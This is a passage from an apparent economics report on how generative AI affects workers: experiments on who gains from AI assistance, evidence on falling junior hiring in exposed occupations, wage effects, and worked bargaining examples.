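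Pay gaps between workers can also be a misleading guide to concentration. Jackson and Kanik consider a single company that controls AI production. It keeps the price high, so firms adopt less AI, replaceable workers lose less and builders gain less. Wages are more equal than under competition, but total output is lower and the monopolist collects a profit that competition would eliminate.

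## Which workers gain most from AI assistance in experiments

The theories disagree about who gains from AI assistance partly because they make different assumptions about how much AI can do and how often it is right. Since 2020, researchers have compared people who had AI tools with similar people who didn't. In most of these studies, the weaker workers gained most, but in a few the stronger ones did, and some people did worse with AI than without it.

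### Early studies of people in the same job

In the best-known study, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Starting in late 2020, their company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. The company could train only small groups at a time, so agents on the same team got the tool in different months, and the economists could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

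Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 percent more, while the most experienced got slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Managers decided who got the assistant first, so this wasn't a randomized experiment. The average gain looked like 24 percent before the economists adjusted for differences between agents. But a small randomized pilot gave similar results to the main study, so the gain is probably real.

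*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks typical of their occupations. A randomly chosen half could use an early version of ChatGPT. The chatbot cut the average time by 40 percent and raised the quality of the work by 18 percent. People who wrote worse without it gained more. The tasks didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, according to MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, so they suited an early chatbot.

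In a 2023 experiment, published in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 people at Boston Consulting Group. The title refers to how AI can be very good at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. On tasks GPT-4 could do well, consultants with access to it finished 12 percent more, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that was over 40 percent better. Consultants who started in the bottom half improved by 43 percent, and those in the top half by 17 percent.

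Early coding assistants seemed to have a similar effect. In field experiments at three companies, 4,867 software developers completed 26 percent more tasks on average when they had an assistant. MIT Sloan reports that the less experienced developers used it more and gained more from it.

### People with different levels of education

Everyone in those studies already had the job, or at least the degree, so the results are weak evidence about people employers would never consider for the same work. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina in late 2025 for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* The less educated group had a high school diploma and at most the early part of a further degree. The more educated group had completed at least half of such a degree, and most had finished it.

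Participants read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to use a short report with a table and a graph to find the cause, then reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Afterwards, everyone answered a few more questions about the same problem without AI.

The table shows scores in standard deviations, relative to the scores of less educated people who never had the assistant. A gain of one standard deviation would move an average person past about a third of that group.

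| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Main task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Later questions, never had AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, had AI for the main task | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

On the main task, the AI assistant closed three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Less educated people with the assistant also did much better than more educated people without it.

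Experiments like this can exaggerate how much AI narrows performance gaps if the best people already score near the maximum and have little room to improve. That probably didn't happen here, because even with AI only 13 percent of the less educated group and 21 percent of the more educated group scored in the top category. Another AI model graded the answers, but two economics students who graded a sample by hand mostly agreed with it.

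Differences in how the two groups used the assistant help explain why the gap didn't close completely. The chat logs show that both groups sent it about three messages and asked for help with about 61 percent of the task. But the more educated people gave it more detailed instructions, while the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's text into their answer unchanged.

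### When AI made people worse

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave some, chosen at random, a business adviser built on GPT-4. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit.

The average combined different results for two groups of owners, according to the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to act on different parts of it.

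The consultants at Boston Consulting Group also tried a task beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those who used AI were less likely to reach the correct answer than those who did not.

AI can also hurt people who are already good at their jobs. In early 2024, Alibaba ran an experiment with 5,940 recently hired customer service agents on its shopping site Taobao. About half, chosen at random, got an assistant built on Alibaba's own Qwen models. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that these agents identified the customer's problem 8 percent faster and received slightly better ratings. Customers came back with the same problem just as often, probably because the assistant gave agents no new authority to solve it.

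Ni and colleagues then sorted the agents into five groups by their earlier ratings. On a five-point scale, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 in the lowest group and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest. These effects are suspiciously large, since the effect across all agents was only 0.04 and the lowest group used the AI's suggestions in just 39 percent of its chats.

Some of the pattern may be due to chance. Agents with unusually bad ratings one month tend to do better the next, and those with unusually good ratings tend to do worse, with or without AI. Comparing agents with others in the same group who didn't have the assistant should remove this effect, but the mismatch with the average makes it hard to be sure it did.

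Other evidence also suggests that the best agents did worse with the assistant. The share of their customers who came back with the same problem rose by 0.9 percentage points. Taobao agents handle several chats at once, and when the best agents used the assistant, they seemed to spend longer in other chats and reply more slowly toward the end of each conversation. They used its suggestions less than anyone else, so they weren't relying on it too much.

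METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, found something similar among programmers. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. When METR repeated the experiment later that year, ten of the same developers seemed to be 18 percent faster with AI and 47 new ones 4 percent faster, though both results could be due to chance. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Findings about who gains from AI can therefore be out of date within a year.

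### What separates leveling from widening

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, explain many of these results by the judgement burden, their term for the expertise someone needs to tell good AI output from bad. Weaker users can follow output that is nearly always good or that someone else has checked, but they lack the knowledge to check it themselves.

This fits most of the studies. The customer support assistant had learned from the company's most successful conversations, so it could pass on methods that new agents hadn't picked up yet. The best agents already used those methods, so they had little to gain.

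The study of consultants is the best evidence that the model's reliability matters, because people from the same firm used the same model for different tasks. GPT-4 narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger consultants on tasks it did well, and led some consultants to wrong answers on a task it did badly.

In Kenya, the AI adviser's only information about each business was what the owner typed, and the owner had to decide which of its open-ended suggestions made sense. In Argentina, the researchers had already loaded the assistant with the report, which contained everything participants needed for a good answer. Much real work is more like running a shop in Kenya, so the Argentine experiment may overstate how much AI narrows gaps between workers in practice.

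Dang and Nguyen also tested AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides that a teaching assistant, rather than the students, had checked. Students received these materials in one half of a first-year economics course at a British university. The share of marks below 60 percent fell by about 25 percentage points relative to the other half of the course and the previous year's students. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks.

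This is what their theory predicts, but it isn't a strong test, because no group received the same materials unchecked. Extra study guides might help weaker students most, regardless of who writes or checks them.

Skill in using AI may also be partly separate from skill at the job. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 university students, mostly engineering undergraduates, teach themselves how language models work over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except AI. The ChatGPT group learned more on average. Skill at questioning the chatbot and checking its answers predicted who gained most, but grades and prior knowledge didn't. Students who lacked that skill gained little or did worse. Giving beginners a map of the main concepts reduced the differences.

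If this is right, AI could put a new group of people ahead, different from those with the best degrees. However, the sample was small, and the students rated their own skill with AI in a survey beforehand. In Argentina, more educated people also gave better instructions, so the new advantage may largely overlap with the old one.

The evidence on programmers is harder to reconcile. The three field experiments found larger gains for less experienced developers, but Cruces and colleagues cite research by Daniotti and coauthors on more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mostly to experienced ones. A beginner can accept suggested code as easily as an expert, but is probably worse at judging whether it will cause trouble later. A study that counts finished tasks could therefore find that AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts where one that measured software quality would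 not.

Most of these results come from old models. The customer support study used GPT-3, the Kenyan owners and the consultants used GPT-4, and even GPT-4.1 is far behind current models. More reliable AI should require less judgment from workers and help weaker workers with more tasks. At some point, though, the work may need so little judgment that the employer could do without the worker.

### Taking the tool away

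It matters for workers whether they learn from AI or perform better only while using it. Customer support agents seem to have learned from their AI assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when technical faults took the assistant offline, agents were still more productive than they had been before they first got it. The effect was strongest for agents who had followed its suggestions closely.

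The Argentine results are less encouraging. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on the later questions than those who hadn't, compared with a gain of 1.24 on the main task. The later questions came right after the task and were about the same problem, so the results don't show that anyone could solve a new one. Still, they rule out the worst case, in which people who had used AI would have done worse than those who never had it.

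Among people who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent more time than average on the task and those who spent less wrote equally good answers, but those who took longer scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher on the later questions. People chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may simply have been more conscientious, but adjusting for age, education and work experience didn't change the pattern much.

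Other studies do find harm. In a high school mathematics experiment by Bastani and coauthors, which Dang and Nguyen discuss, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in practice but then worse in an exam without it. A version designed as a tutor, with safeguards, mostly avoided this harm. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve programmers' productivity but harm their understanding.

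Quispe and Xu found that developers took up new programming languages when they started using Claude Code. To check whether this was only the agent's work, they removed every change that listed Claude as a coauthor, and about two-thirds of the increase remained. The developers may have learned something, or they may also have used AI in ways that left no trace. Quispe and Xu say that people can now deliver software in more languages, but they don't claim that people could write it unaided.

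People can also become dependent on a tool without losing any skill. Many of METR's developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR paid them $50 an hour and let them choose the tasks. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

A worker's bargaining power depends a lot on who controls the AI tool. A programmer who can't work without a product that any employer would provide can still change jobs. But a support agent who relies on her company's own assistant would lose it if she left, so it raises her output much more than it improves her options elsewhere.

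### More code, but not much more software

Most of these experiments measured a single task, and a gain on one task can shrink a lot before it reaches the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied this using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows how much activity increased for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

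| Stage of the work | Activity with all three tools, as a multiple of activity without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Developers didn't adopt these tools at random, so someone might install an agent just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues matched people by their earlier activity to reduce this problem, and other coding tools didn't show the same effect.

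Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption to keep the example simple), the amount that gets through the next stage is

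Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the code and H is the human effort spent on reviewing it. Suppose both start at 1. Doubling the code raises Y by 21 percent, and ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent, because the reviewers couldn't keep up. From then on, Y grows only if the reviewers do more.

Customers may limit the gains further. The number of new apps has grown in most of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps hasn't risen. Either many of the additional apps aren't very good, or people take a long time to find them.

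The increase in commits was larger among less active developers, but this isn't clear evidence that AI helps less skilled workers more, because a less active developer may be very skilled and spend most of her time on something else. The employer also sells software rather than commits, so a worker who produces nearly three times as many commits hasn't become nearly three times as valuable.

### Does leveling give workers power?

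Most of these experiments measured output, not pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no wage data and couldn't tell whether the company started hiring different people. Managers told them that bonuses for meeting targets, such as chats per hour, made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay. Agents who got faster may have earned more, at least until the company raised its targets.

In Argentina, the researchers ranked people only against others with the same education and the same access to AI, and paid them according to their rank. This was a reasonable way to be fair, but it meant AI greatly improved people's work without changing their average pay. The gap widened in the Kenyan experiment, which came closest to measuring income because owners of small businesses largely live on the profits.

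The effect of leveling on pay depends on how easily employers can replace people. Suppose that a novice produces 50 and an expert 80, that anyone could earn 20 elsewhere, and that the employer can always hire another novice. A novice then earns only 20, which leaves the employer 30. The employer would also have that 30 if the expert left and a novice took over, so an even split of the surplus gives the expert a wage of 35. Now suppose a tool raises the novice's output by 30 percent and the expert's by 5 percent, roughly the pattern in customer support.

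| | Novice's wage | Expert's wage | Employer keeps from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 20 | 35 | 75 |
| After, if plenty of other novices could use it | 20 | 29.5 | 99.5 |
| After, if employers compete for novices and their pay rises by the full gain | 35 | 44.5 | 69.5 |

The expert's premium over the novice falls from 15 to 9.5 in both cases, because it is half of the difference in their output. The smaller premium doesn't determine whether workers are better off. In the middle row, the novice is much more productive but no better paid, the expert earns less, and the employer gets more than the whole gain. The experiments show that the difference in output often shrinks, but they can't show which of the last two rows is more realistic.

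The customer support study contains some evidence on replacing workers who leave. Call centers lose about 60 percent of their agents each year, by one industry estimate, and each departure in the United States costs the company $10,000 to $20,000. An agent's threat to leave carries weight partly because a beginner would work more slowly for months. That threat is weaker if AI assistance lets beginners reach in two months the standard that usually takes six.

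Customers were also more polite to these agents and asked to speak to a manager less often, and fewer of the newer agents quit. The agents didn't need bargaining power to get these benefits, and they would probably lose them if the company withdrew the tool.

As with London's taxis, leveling can help people who couldn't get the work before. If a high school graduate with AI can do better than a more educated person without it, some employers may stop asking for degrees, which would give people without them more power in the labor market. But Cruces and colleagues didn't study hiring, and an employer could give the tool to degree holders, who still did slightly better with it.

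The employer's best alternative to a novice with AI may also be AI alone, rather than another novice. People in Argentina who used the assistant pasted AI text whole into 64 percent of their answers, and those who asked for a lot of help did just as well if they spent little time on the task. A review of more than 100 experiments, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the person adds little, leveling is close to automation, and a rise in her measured productivity is almost no guide to her bargaining position.

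People who do the parts of a job that AI hasn't sped up should be in a strong bargaining position. When code is abundant, for example, the amount of finished software depends almost entirely on the people who review and release it. This advantage may not last, because Demirer and colleagues' estimates suggest that autocomplete helped only with writing code, while newer agents have already begun to help with later stages.

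## What has happened to jobs and pay since 2022

If AI lets beginners do much better work, employers could hire more of them, pay them more, or get by with fewer. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American employers seem less willing to hire young people for jobs that AI can do or help with, while pay has changed less. Economists still disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

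The most detailed evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated in August 2026. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each task.

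Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed group it grew by 4 percent. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would have employed 110 young people by 2026 for every 100 in 2022. They employed only 89, a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

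The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and this change was at least as large in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The people losing out are therefore mostly those who were never hired, and they have nobody to object on their behalf as a union can for workers facing layoffs.

### Jobs where AI takes over and jobs where it assists

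Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether the decline depends on how people use AI. They used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to measure roughly whether people in each occupation mostly hand tasks over to the model or work on them with it. The table shows how much faster or slower employment grew, in percentage points, in occupations with one standard deviation more of each kind of use, holding overall Claude use constant.

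| Age | More automating use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Chance could easily explain most of the smaller numbers. The clear results are the losses linked to automating use among people under 31 and, less strongly, the gains linked to complementary use among people over 40.

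This is roughly what supporters of augmentation would predict. But it doesn't show that redesigning a tool to assist people would save their jobs, because the occupations differ in many other ways. For example, work that someone can hand to a chatbot with a short instruction is probably also easier to send abroad. The usage data in the table date from March 2025, more than two years after the decline began, so some people may have handed tasks to Claude because their employers had already stopped hiring juniors. The data also cover only what Claude's users do, which may differ from what their employers are planning.

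Another weakness is that people in the occupations with the lowest shares of complementary use hardly use Claude at all, so the comparison is partly between jobs with AI and jobs without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they excluded occupations with little use. With newer usage data, from September 2025 to April 2026, the loss linked to automating use among the youngest workers is still 8.4 points. The small gain linked to complementary use becomes a small loss, but neither the gain nor the loss is distinguishable from zero. Even a clear fall in employment wouldn't prove that machines had replaced people, since a tool that only makes workers faster also reduces jobs if customers don't buy much more.

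The three economists suspect that the young have done worse because of the type of knowledge their jobs require. Codified knowledge can be learned from textbooks and written procedures, while people pick up tacit knowledge through practice and from colleagues. The economists' rough measures were mainly the education an occupation requires, for codified knowledge, and the experience and on-the-job training it requires, for tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge.

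This fits Brynjolfsson's earlier argument that workers are safest while what they know exists only in their heads. The benefit of tacit knowledge holds up after an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the harm to people with codified knowledge could then be due to chance.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Throughout the study, anything other than AI that hurt young graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI, because graduates are much more likely to have exposed jobs. In the least exposed group, no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation have degrees. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups for workers aged 22 to 25, using firms with records going back to 2018.

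| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of graduates | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

The last figure could be due to chance. Whether −18 or −9 is closer to the truth depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, the adjustment removes a rival explanation. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.

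Remote work could matter more than the table suggests. It may have made beginners less attractive to hire, perhaps because they are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler, which used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't find this in the payroll records, even when they copy the study's method as closely as they can, so the results probably differ because the data are different.

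The pandemic also complicates the timing. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose to about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. Some of that fall only reversed the pandemic rise. But relative employment was back to roughly its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and the end of the pandemic boom can't easily explain why it then fell for more than three years, including after interest rates had peaked.

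The decline is much smaller in the Census Bureau's large American Community Survey, which is another reason for caution. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points at ADP's firms and 2 points, or possibly zero, in the survey. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differed most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain part of the difference. ADP's sample also leans toward large firms, so some young people may have found similar work at small ones.

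In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data. They don't regard their paper, or any single study, as definitive. AI probably explains some of the shortfall, since the decline varies with automating use and age in a way we wouldn't expect from interest rates or remote work. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. But 19 percent is probably too high an estimate of AI's effect on young workers in exposed jobs nationwide.

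### Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not, because anything else that affected young graduates after 2022 presumably affected many firms in both groups. They use LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements that cover about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms had done this by March 2025, but these firms are large and account for about 16 percent of employment in the data.

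In the May 2026 version of the study, junior employment at adopting firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms in the six quarters after the end of 2022. Before that, it had followed the same trend in both groups. Senior employment had grown faster at adopting firms since 2015 and continued to. As in the payroll data, the decline in junior employment came mainly from reduced hiring. Juniors already at adopting firms left less often than before and were slightly more likely to get promoted.

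Hosseini and Lichtinger explain how these findings can be consistent with the experiments, in which beginners usually gained most from AI. Suppose a firm's juniors spend 100 hours on ten tasks of equal length. AI takes over two of the tasks and makes juniors 25 percent faster at the other eight, which now take 64 hours. To keep the juniors as busy as before, the firm would have to give them four or five tasks of similar length that used to go to seniors. AI could make this possible by making juniors better at difficult work. In the job advertisements, though, tasks that AI can do became rarer in junior roles at firms that adopted AI, and senior tasks didn't noticeably move into those roles. Beginners may have become more capable, but these firms don't seem to have given them more advanced work.

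The decline in junior hiring began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger think employers may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, although their data can't test this. If they are right, the threat of automation can reduce employment as well as pay, and hiring could recover if AI does less than employers expected. In Leduc and Liu's model, the threat led firms to post more vacancies because a robot could fill them, whereas a firm that hires a junior worker now may have to dismiss her later.

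A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), finds no such effect. In late 2024, the researchers and the national statistics office surveyed 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots didn't cut young workers, or anyone else, more than similar workplaces that didn't encourage it.

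Both results had appeared by the end of 2024, so improvements in AI can't explain the difference. The results may differ because encouraging people to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. The American adopters could also differ from other firms in ways unrelated to AI, although adjusting for industry and checking firms' sensitivity to interest rates didn't change the result. Both studies would miss a change that affected all firms equally. If every employer hired fewer juniors because it expected AI to improve, firms that had adopted AI would look no different from the rest.

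Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cite a finding that employment at firms that adopted enterprise AI grew by 10 percent over the next two years. Firms that spent the most on AI per employee accounted for most of that growth. Growing firms may simply have more to spend on AI, but the finding makes it harder to believe that adopting AI usually leads a firm to shrink.

### What happens to the time people save

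Danish chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who didn't use chatbots and got no encouragement. That might look like a reward for using AI, but they had earned more before ChatGPT existed. Much the same problem affected the early research on computers and pencils. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in each group's pay after November 2022, they found no effect on earnings, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. (The study is better known by its earlier title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.)

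A small average effect isn't surprising if most people save little time. But Humlum and Vestergaard also found no gain in pay for people who said they saved more than an hour a day, which is more surprising. Someone who does eight hours' work in seven produces about 14 percent more per hour. If half of that reached her pay, as in the earlier bargaining example, she would earn 7 percent more. Workers may overestimate the time they save, or their employers may not notice it. Workers may also accept the same pay because the work has become more pleasant.

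Wages didn't respond even in software and marketing, where employees negotiate individually, and the result was similar for teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements. This is weak evidence against the view that institutions determine who gains, because the estimates for single occupations are imprecise and the gains may have been too small to bargain over.

Changing jobs may be a better route to higher pay. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support or office work, which don't require formal credentials. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This fits the idea that AI gives people access to expertise they lacked, which would improve their options outside their current job. But people often change occupation for higher pay, so a fairer comparison would be with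 non-users who also moved.

In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. About 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI. Earnings hadn't risen even for these users.

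Workers in South Korea seem to have kept more of the time they saved with AI for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work. Those who had used it in the past week said it reduced their working time by 3.8 percent on average, though about half had saved almost no time. People who saved more time didn't produce more, with a correlation of just 0.008 between time saved and change in output.

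Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gains as leisure on the job. That may be too strong, because the share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, while the 3.8 percent time saving is about an hour and a half. Much of the rest may have gone into other tasks. All these figures are people's own estimates, and 36 percent of users said their output had fallen, often because they weren't used to the tools yet.

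Still, people who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output stayed the same. A worker can get an easier day without asking anyone, but she can keep it only while her employer doesn't know how long the work takes, or doesn't mind. Truck drivers had similar slack in their schedules until companies could track them.

### Pay in exposed jobs

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, finds that AI has already held down wages. Apollo's economists compared occupations highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones before and after 2023. Real wages in the highly exposed occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less, while employment didn't change significantly. Apollo estimates the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

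The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The study covers 321 of the roughly 800 occupations in the official statistics, and only 11 count as highly exposed, according to a CNBC report summarized in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026). Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute thinks the sample is too small to be convincing. He also points out that if AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings elsewhere and raise other workers' pay, which would widen the gap even if nobody in an exposed job lost pay. Technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, so programmers' pay growth was likely to slow anyway.

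Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected wages in any industry or group. But he expects it to eventually affect Americans' pay more than the number of jobs, partly because the United States has a relatively weak safety net.

Apollo finds lower pay and no change in jobs, whereas the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues finds fewer jobs for the young and little change in base pay. Among people who stayed with the same employer, the payroll study does show real base pay growing a little more slowly in exposed jobs, which hints at Apollo's result. Among new hires, pay showed no clear relationship with exposure for the young and grew slightly faster in exposed jobs for older workers. ADP's base pay figures also leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares. These make up a lot of the income in many exposed jobs, and an employer who wanted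 to pay less could cut them first.

Averages can also hide large changes in opposite directions. David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two kinds of clerks whose work changed because of computers over the past 40 years.

| Occupation | Change in employment | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | −32% | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |

If a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, fewer people may end up doing it, but those who remain need more expertise and can earn more. If it takes over the difficult parts, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall. Computers took over the easy parts of some clerks' jobs and the difficult parts of others', so a study that put all these clerks in one group could find a small average effect on pay and miss what happened to each kind.

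*Augmented Human Capital*, a 2026 study, found a much larger wage premium for augmentable work at the top of the pay scale, which gives some support to the worry that augmentation mostly rewards people who are already well paid. The study used a 2024 survey of 105,517 workers in Colombia. AI models scored how much AI could assist each occupation, and the study tested whether people in high-scoring occupations earned more where firms had adopted more AI.

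But the study never observes anyone using AI. It infers adoption from how many workers have formal jobs, how educated they are, how much they earn and how many work at large firms. The adoption measure therefore already includes the earnings it is used to explain, and professionals at large firms would probably be well paid even without AI. The survey also covers a single year, so it can't show that anyone's pay rose when AI arrived. The size of the effect is unclear too, because the text gives a premium of 0.164 for formal workers and the main table gives 0.051. The pattern may be real, but it could easily reflect older advantages that have little to do with AI.

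### What unchanged pay says about bargaining power

Pay can stay flat even if AI has changed workers' bargaining power, because different changes in the bargaining formula can cancel out. In each case below, the worker and the employer split the surplus evenly.

| What has changed | Output | Worker's fallback | Employer's fallback | Wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
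| A tool raises output and makes her easier to replace | 70 | 20 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| A tool raises output while other jobs become scarcer | 70 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| A tool saves time and she takes it as leisure | 60 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 25 |

A payroll record would show a wage of 35 in every row, but the employer keeps the whole gain in the second and third rows, and the worker keeps it in the fourth.

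The fall in hiring makes the third row plausible for young people in exposed occupations. If fewer employers want beginners, those who already have jobs have fewer employers to move to. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports that Americans now quit their jobs about as rarely as in the mid-2010s, and quotes a JPMorgan strategist who thinks people in exposed industries have become more desperate to keep their jobs and demand less pay. But quits have fallen across the economy, and the strategist was giving an impression rather than measured results. None of these studies recorded what other offers workers could get, or how easily their employers could have replaced them.

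Experienced workers may be in a better bargaining position. Their employment has held up even in jobs exposed to AI, and firms that hire few juniors depend more on the seniors they have. Yet their base pay hasn't risen noticeably faster, so either their bargaining position hasn't improved much or they haven't used it.

Profit data would help show who is gaining, but the studies of workers don't include it. Humlum and Vestergaard had financial records for Danish firms only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether employers kept what workers didn't get. Apollo's economists suggest that some companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down raises, but slower wage growth alone doesn't show that profits rose. Labor's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, 凤凰网科技 reports. That is consistent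 with employers keeping more, but the share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT.

Working conditions are even harder to measure. The Korean survey covered leisure and satisfaction but didn't track pay, and payroll records don't cover the pace of work, monitoring or whether staff had any say in how the firm introduced AI. Payroll data would look the same for a support agent whose pay hasn't changed since 2022 whether her day has become easier or software now times her breaks.

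## Whether augmentation lasts, and who keeps the expertise

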